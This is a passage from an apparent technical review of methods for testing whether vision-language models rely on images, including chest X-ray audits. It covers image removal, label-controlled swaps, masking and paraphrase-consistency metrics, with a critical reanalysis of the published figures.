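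Accuracy can't show whether the model relies too heavily on reports either, because the labels come from the reports. An answer that departs from the report is likely to count as wrong, even if the X-ray supports it. Balanced accuracy was 77% with the report alone, 67% with the X-ray alone and 72% with both, but the drop from 77% to 72% doesn't necessarily mean that adding the X-ray made the answers worse.

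### Three ways to remove an image

Evaluators who want to know what a model does without an image can delete it, replace it with a plain grey rectangle, or replace it with random noise. These test different things:

- Deleting the image also removes its tokens, which leaves the text-only baseline.
- A grey rectangle keeps the image tokens but contains nothing to see. This shows whether the model needs any content or only the presence of an image.
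- Noise has plenty of detail but no objects. An answer that differs from the answer to grey shows that the model reacts to pixels, though not that it recognises anything.

*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) ran all three tests on models that had to choose a driving action for each of 144 frames from a simulated road. SmolVLM, a small open model, kept its original action for 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but for only 10% when there was no image. It mostly reacted to whether an image was there. The grey test alone would suggest that it ignores the image, and the deletion test alone would suggest that it depends on the image almost completely.

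MiniCPM-V-4.5 changed its action on every frame under all three kinds of removal, the highest possible score. It chose to slow down on 142 of the 144 real frames and to stop whenever the road was missing. It could tell a road from a blank picture, but that isn't enough for driving, and its choice among the real frames had no detectable relation to the distance to the vehicle ahead.

Which model scores higher can also depend on whether the image is removed or replaced with an unrelated one. On a test of possessive words in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o scored 70% and Llama-4-Scout 39% with no image, but with an unrelated image GPT-4o scored 27% and Llama-4-Scout 48%.

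### Mirages

When the image is missing, the best answer is usually to point that out. Asadi and colleagues call a response a "mirage" when it describes, without any sign of doubt, an image the model never received. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model invents details within a real context, such as an extra object in a real photograph.

One study measured how often models respond as if they can see an image when none was provided. It sent them 200 questions across 20 categories, including "What is the license plate number shown?", without images. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and any response that did neither counted as a mirage. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the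 visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

The models gave specific details that contradicted each other. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd. It also reported disease far more often than normal results when asked about medical images that didn't exist.

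Later work found similar rates with other tests. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with black images and with real images that didn't match the question, and found rates of 45% to 88%.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to training. A model learns by assigning high probability to the correct answer, and the best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by only

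*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the image settles a yes-or-no question that was evenly balanced, it adds 1 bit. If the wording already made "yes" 99% likely, it adds only 0.08 bits, so training gives the model little reason to look. Training data also rarely include a missing or unrelated image, so the model never learns how to respond to one. When Ahmed and colleagues trained models on such cases, mirage rates fell to between 3% and 18%. The cost was that one of the models, trained four times, then declined to answer on 3.5% to 25% of valid images.

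### Accuracy without images

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues define a *mirage score* as accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. The score averaged 70–80% for four leading models across six benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

This ratio doesn't correct for chance. On balanced yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them still keeps 71% of its accuracy (50 ÷ 70). One correction is to subtract the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. The table does this for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each, using the numbers of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report.

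| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

Without the images, the models still did much better than chance, but the correction makes a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro is well below the 70–80% average, so that average shouldn't be applied to every model.

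Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model and scored over 10% higher than the radiologists' average. This shows that the questions contain patterns that predict the answers, but the multimodal models may not have used those patterns, since the small model had trained on this benchmark specifically.

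Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reasons. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they asked the same questions without mentioning that the image was missing. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is there. That is possible, but the result comes from one model and one added instruction, and changes of wording can affect accuracy for many reasons. There is firmer support for the practical lesson that an evaluator who asks a model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text.

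How much a model can answer without images depends heavily on the benchmark. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports average scores above 95% on ordinary commonsense questions with noise in place of the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that open models' accuracy collapsed without the image on questions written to require it. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten domains and found that having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

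### Filtering out the guessable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for comparing models on existing benchmarks. Each model first answers all the questions without images. The evaluator then removes every question that any model got right and tests the models with images on the rest. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, 240 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

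Luck accounts for much of this. If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so B-Clean would remove about half of a benchmark even if the questions contained no clues to the answers. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, close to the 79% expected if the three models' correct answers were independent, so the models weren't all succeeding on the same set of easy questions.

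The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. Every model answered each of them wrong without the image, so a model that repeated its text-only answers would score 0%, not the 20% expected from chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is below chance but still shows that some of its answers changed when it had the images. Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores depend on which models take part and are only useful for comparing those models.

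### What accuracy without images says about answers with them

Low accuracy without images can mean that a model declined to answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer, which was the right response.

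High accuracy without images also doesn't rule out careful reading of the images when they are present. Suppose a model answers every question correctly from the image, but could guess 80% of the answers from the text alone. It would keep 80% of its accuracy when the images are removed. Asadi and colleagues accept this, writing "We do not claim that models never use images".

Accuracy with and without images sets limits on how often the images changed whether an answer was right. On questions from the medical journal JAMA, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 86.6% with images and 82.9% without. The images must have changed whether its answer was right on at least 3.7% of the questions, the difference between the two scores. The figure could be as high as 30.5%, the sum of the two error rates, if GPT-5 got no question wrong both times. Comparing the two answers to each question would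 narrow this range, but it wouldn't show which answers came from the image, because a model that reads the image correctly gives the same answer as one that guesses correctly. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026), which makes this comparison, treats the result as a proxy for mirages that occur when an image is present.

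## Swaps that control the correct answer

A random swap changes the picture without controlling whether the answer should change. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan report each model's "swap sensitivity", the share of answers that change when another patient's X-ray replaces the original. They take a low value as a sign that a model ignores the image. A high value is harder to interpret, because the model may be reacting to the patient's build, the brightness of the scan or a pacemaker wire rather than to the finding in the question.

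Sorting the swaps by label afterwards, as Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues do in ModaLens, helps only partly. When the label changed and the report was present, MedGemma-27B kept its answer in 95.7% of trials. It was right about the original X-ray and wrong about the substitute in 61.3% of all trials, and the reverse in 34.4%. In the other 4.3% it flipped, so it was either right both times or wrong both times, and the flip rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. To count only the flips where both answers are right, an evaluator has to start from questions that the model first answered correctly.

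Lotfinia and colleagues do this in their audit of chest X-ray models, and they choose each substitute by its label. If the question is whether an X-ray shows pneumonia and it does, they replace it once with another patient's X-ray that also shows pneumonia (a same-label swap) and once with an X-ray that doesn't (an opposite-label swap). They then calculate three rates, all in percent:

- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the share of correct answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
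- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the share of correct answers that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR).

The term 100 − UAR is the percentage of correct answers that change when they should not. SSP is therefore how many more answers change, per hundred correct answers, when the label changes too.

The table applies the rates to four imaginary models, on questions where the correct answer is "yes" for half of the X-rays. One model answers "yes" whenever the scan is brighter than average, though brightness is unrelated to the finding.

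| Model | Flip rate, random swap | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every X-ray correctly | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Reads 80% of X-rays correctly | 50% | 80% | 80% | 60 |
| Answers by brightness | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A random swap gives the same result for the perfect reader and the brightness model. Neither controlled swap is enough on its own, because the constant model has a perfect UAR and the brightness model has an OFR of 50%.

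### Why the rates measure correctness

For yes-or-no questions that the model first answered correctly, UAR is the model's accuracy on the same-label replacements, because the correct answer stays the same and only an unchanged answer is right. OFR is the model's accuracy on the opposite-label replacements, because the correct answer switches and, with only two possible answers, a changed answer must be right.

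To link these metrics to the usual measures of a medical test, suppose the model first answered *n* questions correctly, *a* of them with "yes" and *b* with "no".

| Replacements | "Yes" X-rays | "No" X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Same-label | *a* | *b* |
| Opposite-label | *b* | *a* |
| Total | *n* | *n* |

Adding up the correct answers by row gives *n*(UAR + OFR)/100. Adding them up by column gives *n*(TPR + TNR)/100, where TPR is the true positive rate (the share of "yes" X-rays answered "yes") and TNR is the true negative rate (the share of "no" X-rays answered "no"). The two totals count the same answers, so

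SSP = UAR + OFR − 100 = TPR + TNR − 100.

With rates written as fractions, SSP is TPR + TNR − 1, the Youden index. In percentage points, balanced accuracy on the replacement X-rays is 50 + SSP/2, so an SSP of 30 means a balanced accuracy of 65%.

A flip measure with controlled labels measures correctness on the replacement images. The evaluator must know the label of every substitute, so the measure loses the main advantage of flip rates, which is that they need no answer key. But a model can't get a high score by always giving the same answer or by changing its answers erratically.

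Splitting SSP into UAR and OFR gives more information about whether a model leans towards one answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 90% of patients who have a finding and 50% of those who don't. On 100 patients of each kind, it gives 90 correct "yes" answers and 50 correct "no" answers before any swap. If errors on different X-rays are independent, UAR is (81 + 25)/140, or 76%, and OFR is (45 + 45)/140, or 64%. SSP is 40, which matches 90 + 50 − 100. UAR and OFR would be equal if the model had equal true positive and true negative rates, so a UAR well above the OFR suggests that the model leans towards one answer for a given finding.

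Scoring only the questions a model first answered correctly can also raise the score. A model that reads half of the findings perfectly and guesses on the rest has a Youden index of 50 over all questions. But two thirds of its correct answers are on the findings it can read, so its SSP is 67. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also report how often answers change and how accurate they are after the swap for all questions, including those the model first got wrong.

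An earlier version of the audit used only the same-label swap and treated a UAR below 100% as evidence that a model uses the image. GPT-5's UAR was 75.4%. By the argument above, the 24.6% of answers that changed were errors, at least according to the labels, and a model that read every image correctly would have scored 100% and appeared to ignore the image. The earlier version identified the opposite-label swap as the missing complement, and the revision added it. The results below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

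### Eight systems and three categories

The audit has 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays of 1,608 Boston patients, in three blocks:

- 452 questions about a finding that is present, each with a box that a radiologist drew around the evidence.
- 1,400 questions about whether a finding is present, with 50 "yes" and 50 "no" cases for each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal X-rays.
- 696 questions about whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray accurately. Most of the sentences contain a planted error.

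The swap rates use only the 1,852 questions in the first two blocks, because a report sentence has no opposite label.

Five of the eight systems take images and text: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. DeepSeek-R1-7B and MedGemma-27B, which is called without an image, are text-only controls. The last, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding and receives no text.

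Lotfinia and colleagues set the rule for classifying systems before running the opposite-label swap. A system *uses the image* if its SSP is positive and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It *ignores the image* if its UAR is exactly 100% and its OFR exactly 0%, each on at least 100 questions. Any other system is *unstable*.

Four systems use the image by this rule: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and RAD-DINO. Their OFRs ranged from 48.4% to 59.5% and their SSPs from 22.7 to 41.8. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the multimodal models, changed about 54% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. Since OFR is accuracy on the opposite-label X-rays, the model got the other 46% wrong. A model can therefore meet the rule for using the image and still misread many X-rays.

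LLaVA-Med-7B ignores the image. No swap changed any of its correct answers. The two text-only controls necessarily fall into the same category, because the swaps don't change their input.

Mistral-Small-4-119B is the unstable system. Its OFR was 15.0% and its SSP 1.4, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 3.9, so it changed its answer almost as often when the label stayed the same (about 13.6%) as when it changed. "Unstable" is a little misleading here, because Mistral changed fewer answers than any system that uses the image. It answered "no" to nearly everything, and its occasional "yes" had little to do with the label. The rule would also classify as unstable a model that gave the same answer to all but one of a thousand questions.

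### The same test on another hospital's X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. Each system stayed in the same category, and the five whose answers changed at all kept the same order by OFR. The last column below is 50 + SSP/2.

| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Balanced accuracy, original X-rays | Balanced accuracy, replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
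| RAD-DINO | 82.9% | 68.6% | 51.5 | 68.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 75.6% | 59.6% | 34.7 | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 79.3% | 51.4% | 30.8 | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.7% | 49.6% | 26.3 | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 92.1% | 8.7% | 0.8 | 50.8% | 50.4% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B, no image | 100% | 0% | 0 | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, no image | 100% | 0% | 0 | 46.9% | 50.0% |

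For most systems the last two columns nearly agree. The original questions were already balanced for almost every finding, so ordinary balanced accuracy ranks the systems much as the swaps do. The swaps are more useful on an unbalanced dataset, or when an evaluator wants to know whether a particular answer changes with the image. RAD-DINO may score higher on the replacements because its classifiers were trained on CheXpert training images, and the replacements, which could come from any part of the dataset, may include some of those images.

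### A text-only model that beats two multimodal ones

On all 2,548 questions, MedGemma-27B without an image was right 55.3% of the time, ahead of Mistral (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med (47.9%). Always answering "no" would also beat both, at 52.0%. The other three multimodal models scored between 58.2% and 68.8%.

The control's score also depends heavily on the mix of questions. The control answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on the block where every finding is present, 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B. On the 1,400 questions that include both present and absent findings, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% for a constant "no". Lotfinia and colleagues therefore base their main comparison on balanced accuracy over the 1,976 questions that need the image. On that measure the control scored 53.0%, and all four systems that use the image scored significantly higher,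 from 57.4% to 66.0%. For two of them, the advantage was reliably smaller than ten points.

### Noise and a cat

The audit also replaces the X-ray with no image, a fixed square of random noise, or a photograph of a cat. With the noise or the cat, every multimodal model except LLaVA-Med answered "no" to every question about a finding. With no image, they mostly answered "no" or declined to answer.

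This makes it easy to misread the share of correct answers that stay the same after the X-ray is removed. That share was 25.1% to 41.3% for the three multimodal models that use the image, and 87.1% for Mistral. If a model answers "no" to every cat picture, the only correct answers that stay the same are those that were already "no". Mistral's 87.1% therefore reflects how rarely it says "yes", and doesn't show that it could work out 87% of its correct answers from the text. "No" is also a reasonable answer to whether a picture of a cat shows pneumonia. Replacing an X-ray with another X-ray avoids this problem, because both answers remain plausible.

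### Hiding the evidence

A swap changes everything in the picture, so it can't show which part affected the answer. For the 452 questions that come with a box drawn by a radiologist, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the boxed region of the X-ray and asked each question again. As controls, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size in a far corner, or at the mirror position on the other side of the chest.

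Among the systems that use the image, hiding the marked region changed between 6.3% and 33.5% of correct "yes" answers. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed the most, with 33.5% of these answers changing when the marked region was hidden, 15.3% when the mirrored region was hidden and 5.6% when the corner was hidden. Comparison with the corner overstates how specifically the model relies on the marked region, because corners contain little that matters in any X-ray. However, hiding the marked region had a larger effect than either control for all four systems.

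A small effect doesn't show that a model doesn't use the image. Among the four systems that do use it, RAD-DINO had the highest OFR and the weakest response to the mask, probably because it uses the whole X-ray and one black rectangle removes little of what it relies on. The boxes that mark each finding are also imperfect. Two radiologists checked 120 of them and judged that 48% and 39%, respectively, covered the finding's main location. All 15 boxes for an enlarged heart passed, but at most one of the 15 for edema did. Edema is fluid that often spreads through both lungs, so the mask almost certainly left some evidence of it visible. Yet MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 69.7% of its correct answers on edema when the box was hidden, so some of the changes may be a reaction to the damaged image.

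The effect also varied with how the X-ray was taken. Gemma-4-26B changed 72.1% of its correct answers when the X-ray beam had entered from the back, the standard view for patients who can stand, and 21.0% when it had entered from the front, as is usual with portable machines at the bedside. The sickest patients tend to have bedside X-rays, so the difference could matter clinically, but the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in findings between the two groups.

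### Confidence

For all four systems, correct "yes" answers on the X-rays with boxes had lower confidence when they changed under the mask than when they didn't. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other one. The averages were 97.9% and 99.7% for Gemma-4-26B, and 82.3% and 93.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B. One would expect this if the mask mostly changes answers that were already close to the dividing line between "yes" and "no". A hospital that flags low-confidence answers might therefore not catch the ones that don't depend on the image. Gemma's average confidence in its wrong answers was 94.0%.

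The earlier version of the audit reported the reverse, with Gemma averaging 97.5% on answers that changed and 45.6% on those that didn't. But most of the 1,580 answers in the second group were on unmasked X-rays. The group also included correct "no" answers, and its very wide spread suggests that the calculation used the low probability of "yes" for many of them. The revision compares similar sets of answers, so its result is the one to use.

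### Radiologists on the same questions

Two radiologists answered 200 of the questions, half of them "yes" cases, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The eight systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%, each significantly worse than either radiologist. The radiologists viewed the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224, which may explain part of the gap.

The comparison gave very different results on a separate set of 80 X-rays, chosen partly by how well models had done on them. The correct answer for every case in this set is "yes". The majority answer of three radiologists was right 76.3% of the time, the text-only MedGemma-27B scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%. The earlier version of the audit used these 80 cases to report that a text-only model was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist.

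The radiologists' answers also give a human reference for the masks. On the balanced set, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct "yes" answers when the marked region was hidden, and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal models that use the image changed 20.5% to 27.7%. On the set of 80, one of the radiologists changed no answers, so this measure alone could not distinguish a doctor who had looked at every X-ray from LLaVA-Med. A radiologist could have noticed that the masks appeared only on X-rays with the finding.

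The radiologists didn't take the swap test, but by the formula, their balanced accuracies of 86% and 82% would give SSPs of roughly 72 and 64 if the replacement X-rays were equally hard. The best system scored 41.8. The labels come from written reports, as in ModaLens, and errors in them probably explain part of the gap between the radiologists' estimated scores and 100. For edema, the Boston dataset had too few definite negatives, so X-rays with an uncertain label served as "no" cases.

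### What else changes with the label

The substitutes are chosen only to match or oppose the original on the finding in question, so the patient, the other findings, any tubes and wires, and the view (the direction of the beam) can all differ. If patients with pneumonia more often have bedside X-rays, a model could get a positive SSP by recognising bedside X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also calculated the rates and categories using only questions where both substitutes had the same view as the original, but the tubes and other findings could still differ. A positive SSP shows that the answers follow the label or something that tends to come with it.

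Choosing substitute images that resemble the original would leave fewer other differences that could affect the answer. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) does this with what it calls hard negatives. For each question, it uses CLIP, a model that can measure how alike two images are, to find a similar image with a different correct answer. Images that look similar overall may still differ in more than the finding.

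All eight systems have open weights. Lotfinia and colleagues left out closed models because they wanted token probabilities and fixed settings for every run. The swaps require only the models' answers, so anyone with labelled images could run them on a closed model too.

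## Measuring consistency and image use on the same questions

Label-controlled swaps expose a model that always says "yes", but they need a label for every substitute image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, propose a cheaper check that needs no labels. They test each question with paraphrases, ask the original question once more without the image, and classify the question by the two results together:

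consistent(*x*, *q*) = 1 if *f*(*x*, *q*) = *f*(*x*, *q*ₖ) for all *K* paraphrases *q*ₖ, otherwise 0

image-reliant(*x*, *q*) = 1 if *f*(*x*, *q*) ≠ *f*(∅, *q*), otherwise 0

Here *f*(*x*, *q*) is the model's answer to question *q* about image *x*, and ∅ means no image. This gives four quadrants:

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every paraphrase | Ideal | Dangerous |
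| Different answer to at least one paraphrase | Fragile | Worst |

The Dangerous quadrant is called that because a paraphrase test alone would count these answers as successes. A model whose answers all fell in that quadrant would have a flip rate of 0%.

### Five models on two sets of X-rays

The study covers MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Rad and three versions of them fine-tuned for consistency. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One version of MedGemma-4B has these matrices in five of its 34 layers, and another has them in all 34. Training always included the image and aimed to bring the model's yes-or-no probabilities for a question and its paraphrase closer together.

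The correct answer was "yes" for about half of the 98 yes-or-no questions about Boston X-rays and for 81% of the 861 about Spanish X-rays. LLaVA-Rad gave usable results on 78 of the Boston questions and 732 of the Spanish ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the image by leaving out its tokens entirely. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Model | X-rays | Flip rate | Dangerous, share of all questions | Dangerous, share of consistent questions |
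|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Boston | 42.9% | 25.5% | 45% (25 of 56) |
| MedGemma-4B, 5 layers tuned | Boston | 20.4% | 58.2% | 73% (57 of 78) |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | Boston | 4.1% | 78.6% | 82% (77 of 94) |
| LLaVA-Rad | Boston | 30.8% | 65.4% | 94% (51 of 54) |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | Boston | 21.8% | 56.4% | 72% (44 of 61) |
| MedGemma-4B | Spanish | 81.7% | 9.1% | 49% (78 of 158) |
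| MedGemma-4B, 5 layers tuned | Spanish | 43.6% | 53.8% | 95% (463 of 486) |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | Spanish | 23.8% | 60.7% | 80% (523 of 656) |
| LLaVA-Rad | Spanish | 1.5% | 98.5% | 100% (721 of 721) |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | Spanish | 25.4% | 44.7% | 60% (327 of 546) |

LLaVA-Rad on the Spanish X-rays had both the lowest flip rate and the highest Dangerous share. MedGemma-4B's flip rate fell with each step of fine-tuning while its Dangerous share rose. Across the ten rows, the correlation between flip rate and Dangerous share is −0.89. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that making models more consistent tends to make them rely less on the image.

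### How much of the correlation is built in

Only consistent questions can be Dangerous, so the Dangerous share can never exceed one minus the flip rate. More exactly,

Dangerous share = (1 − flip rate) × (share of consistent questions whose answer stays the same without the image).

If the second factor were 75% for every model, the correlation between flip rate and Dangerous share would be exactly −1, even though the models would not differ in how their consistent answers depended on the image.

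Using the last column of the table instead weakens the correlation to about −0.57. With ten data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.88 to 0.10, and the points aren't independent because each model appears twice.

Adding Dangerous and Worst also avoids the built-in link. The sum is the share of all questions whose answer stays the same without the image, and nothing in the definitions ties it to the flip rate. The correlation between the two is still about −0.83, so the association is probably real, but it may not be a trade-off. When a model is nearly undecided, almost any change can alter its answer, including a new wording or a missing image. A model with large margins would do well on the paraphrase test and badly on the removal test, whatever the source of its confidence.

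The result for MedGemma-4B on the Boston X-rays mostly holds. The Dangerous share among consistent questions rises from 45% to 73% and then 82%. The first increase is too large to be explained by chance, but the second could be. On the Spanish X-rays, the share rises from 49% to 95% and then falls to 80%, so more fine-tuning did not steadily increase it.

LLaVA-Rad showed the opposite pattern. On the Boston X-rays, fine-tuning lowered both its flip rate and its Dangerous share, and raised its Ideal share from 3.9% to 21.8%. On the Spanish X-rays, the training meant to reduce flips raised the flip rate from 1.5% to 25.4%.

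The training objective could explain MedGemma-4B's results. A model can satisfy a pure consistency objective perfectly by giving every question the same answer. This happened in a related experiment by Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. With consistency as the only objective, MedGemma-4B learned to say "yes" to everything, a risk for any method that trains a model on its own consensus. They prevented this by also rewarding correct answers:

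loss = ½[KL(*p* ‖ *p*′) + KL(*p*′ ‖ *p*)] − log *p*(*y*) − log *p*′(*y*)

Here *p* and *p*′ are the yes-or-no probabilities for the question and its paraphrase, *y* is the correct answer, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The first part is zero whenever *p* = *p*′, even if both are wrong. Training on both parts reduced flips from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 Boston questions, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a change within sampling error. On 250 Spanish questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. If the model had stopped using the images, its accuracy on a balanced set would probably have dropped. *Consistent but Dangerous* describes its training objective as consistency alone, so its results may reflect that objective more than consistency in general.

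### Why "Ideal" answers were nearly always wrong

On the Spanish X-rays, MedGemma-4B was right on 6.2% of its Ideal questions and 97.2% of its Worst ones. The last column below is again calculated from the published figures.

| Model, Spanish X-rays | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst | All, with image | All, without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.2% | 0.2% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 42.3% | 98% |
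| MedGemma-4B, 5 layers tuned | 26.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 96.1% | 71.7% | 98% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | 1.5% | 5.8% | 54.7% | 43.1% | 41.5% | 62% |
| LLaVA-Rad | none | 100% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 82.6% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | 0% | 7.9% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 61.7% | 96% |

When removing the image changes a yes-or-no answer, exactly one of the two answers is right. With the image, MedGemma-4B was right on 5 of its 80 Ideal questions, so its text-only answer was right on the other 75. By the same reasoning, its text-only answer was right on 411 of the 412 Fragile questions. On Dangerous and Worst questions, the two answers are identical, so the text-only answer was right on 75 and 283 of them, respectively. In total, the text-only answer was right on 844 of 861 questions, or 98%.

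Removing the X-rays would therefore have raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 98%. A question falls in the Ideal or Fragile quadrant when the model's answer differs from its guess without the image. Because that guess is right 98% of the time, an answer that differs from it is nearly always wrong. The tuned LLaVA-Rad had the largest Ideal share on these X-rays, 29.9%, and all 219 of those answers were wrong.

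The high accuracy of Dangerous answers can't be fully explained by the 81% of questions whose answer is "yes", although Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute it to them. Always saying "yes" would score only 81%, not 98%. For the version of MedGemma-4B with five tuned layers, they also report that 76% of the "no" cases, about 124 questions, were Dangerous. Only two of its 463 Dangerous answers were wrong, so it must have answered "no" to nearly all of these 124 questions with or without the X-ray. The model seems to have inferred the answer from the wording of the question, perhaps because some findings were almost always present in this set and others almost always absent.

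This also makes the results for individual findings hard to interpret. With five layers tuned, none of MedGemma-4B's answers about infiltrates or enlarged hilar vessels were Dangerous, but 80.4% of those about enlarged hearts and 95.7% of those about degenerative changes of the spine were. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the model has to use the image when a question requires precise localization. But in their example about infiltrates, the model correctly answered "yes" without the X-ray and incorrectly answered "no" with it.

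The Spanish questions are also far from typical because they come from a "flip bank", a set selected because answers to its questions flip. MedGemma-4B's flip rate of 81.7% on them is therefore a poor guide to its rate on Spanish X-rays in general. Its flip rate on the balanced set of 250 was 13.6%. If the selection used MedGemma-4B's own flips, as PSF-Med's FlipBank of 158 Boston cases does, any altered version of the model would tend to look more consistent on these questions than the original.

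### A perfect reader can look Dangerous

A model that answered every question correctly from the X-ray would never change its answer when a question was paraphrased. Removing the image would change its answer only when its answer without the image was wrong. The share of its answers classed as Dangerous would therefore equal its accuracy without the image. If that accuracy matched MedGemma-4B's on the Spanish questions, 98% of its answers would be classed as Dangerous, even though it had read every X-ray correctly.

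Half of a perfect reader's answers would be Dangerous even if its guesses were no better than a coin toss. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with a Dangerous share above 50%, so a perfect reader could be flagged if its guesses were even slightly better than chance. Seven of the ten rows exceed that limit.

The accuracy of the text-only guesses is a better basis for comparison than a fixed limit. On the Boston questions, where half the answers are "yes", guesses unrelated to the labels would be right about half the time. A model that was right with probability *a* would agree with its own guess with probability *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)/2, which is 50% for any *a*. On consistent questions, MedGemma-4B agreed with its text-only guess 45% of the time, which is close to 50%, while the two tuned versions (73% and 82%) and LLaVA-Rad (94%) were well above it. This is the strongest evidence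 in the study that some models' consistent answers come largely from the text. This comparison assumes that "yes" and "no" are roughly balanced for each finding as well as overall, because otherwise good guesses and good readings of the image would agree more often.

Other experiments confirm that a model can use an image and still give the same answer without it. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers without the image and MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 42.4%, even though both models use the image according to the audit's swap test.

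Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, tested this directly by controlling what the picture and an accompanying note each said about where an object was. Four open models gave 1,510 correct answers when the two agreed. For each answer, they calculated

*G* = *r*(image) − max[*r*(no image), *r*(grey image)],

where *r* is the margin in favour of the answer the model gave with the original image. In 682 cases *G* was zero or negative, so the picture added no support beyond the text. Yet when they reversed the positions in the picture and left the note alone, the margin moved in the right direction in 91% of those cases and the answer changed in 32%. Two of the models account for 636 of the 682 cases, so the percentages mostly describe those two. But the general point doesn't depend on the percentages: a model's answers with the original image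 and with no image don't determine what it would say about the opposite image.

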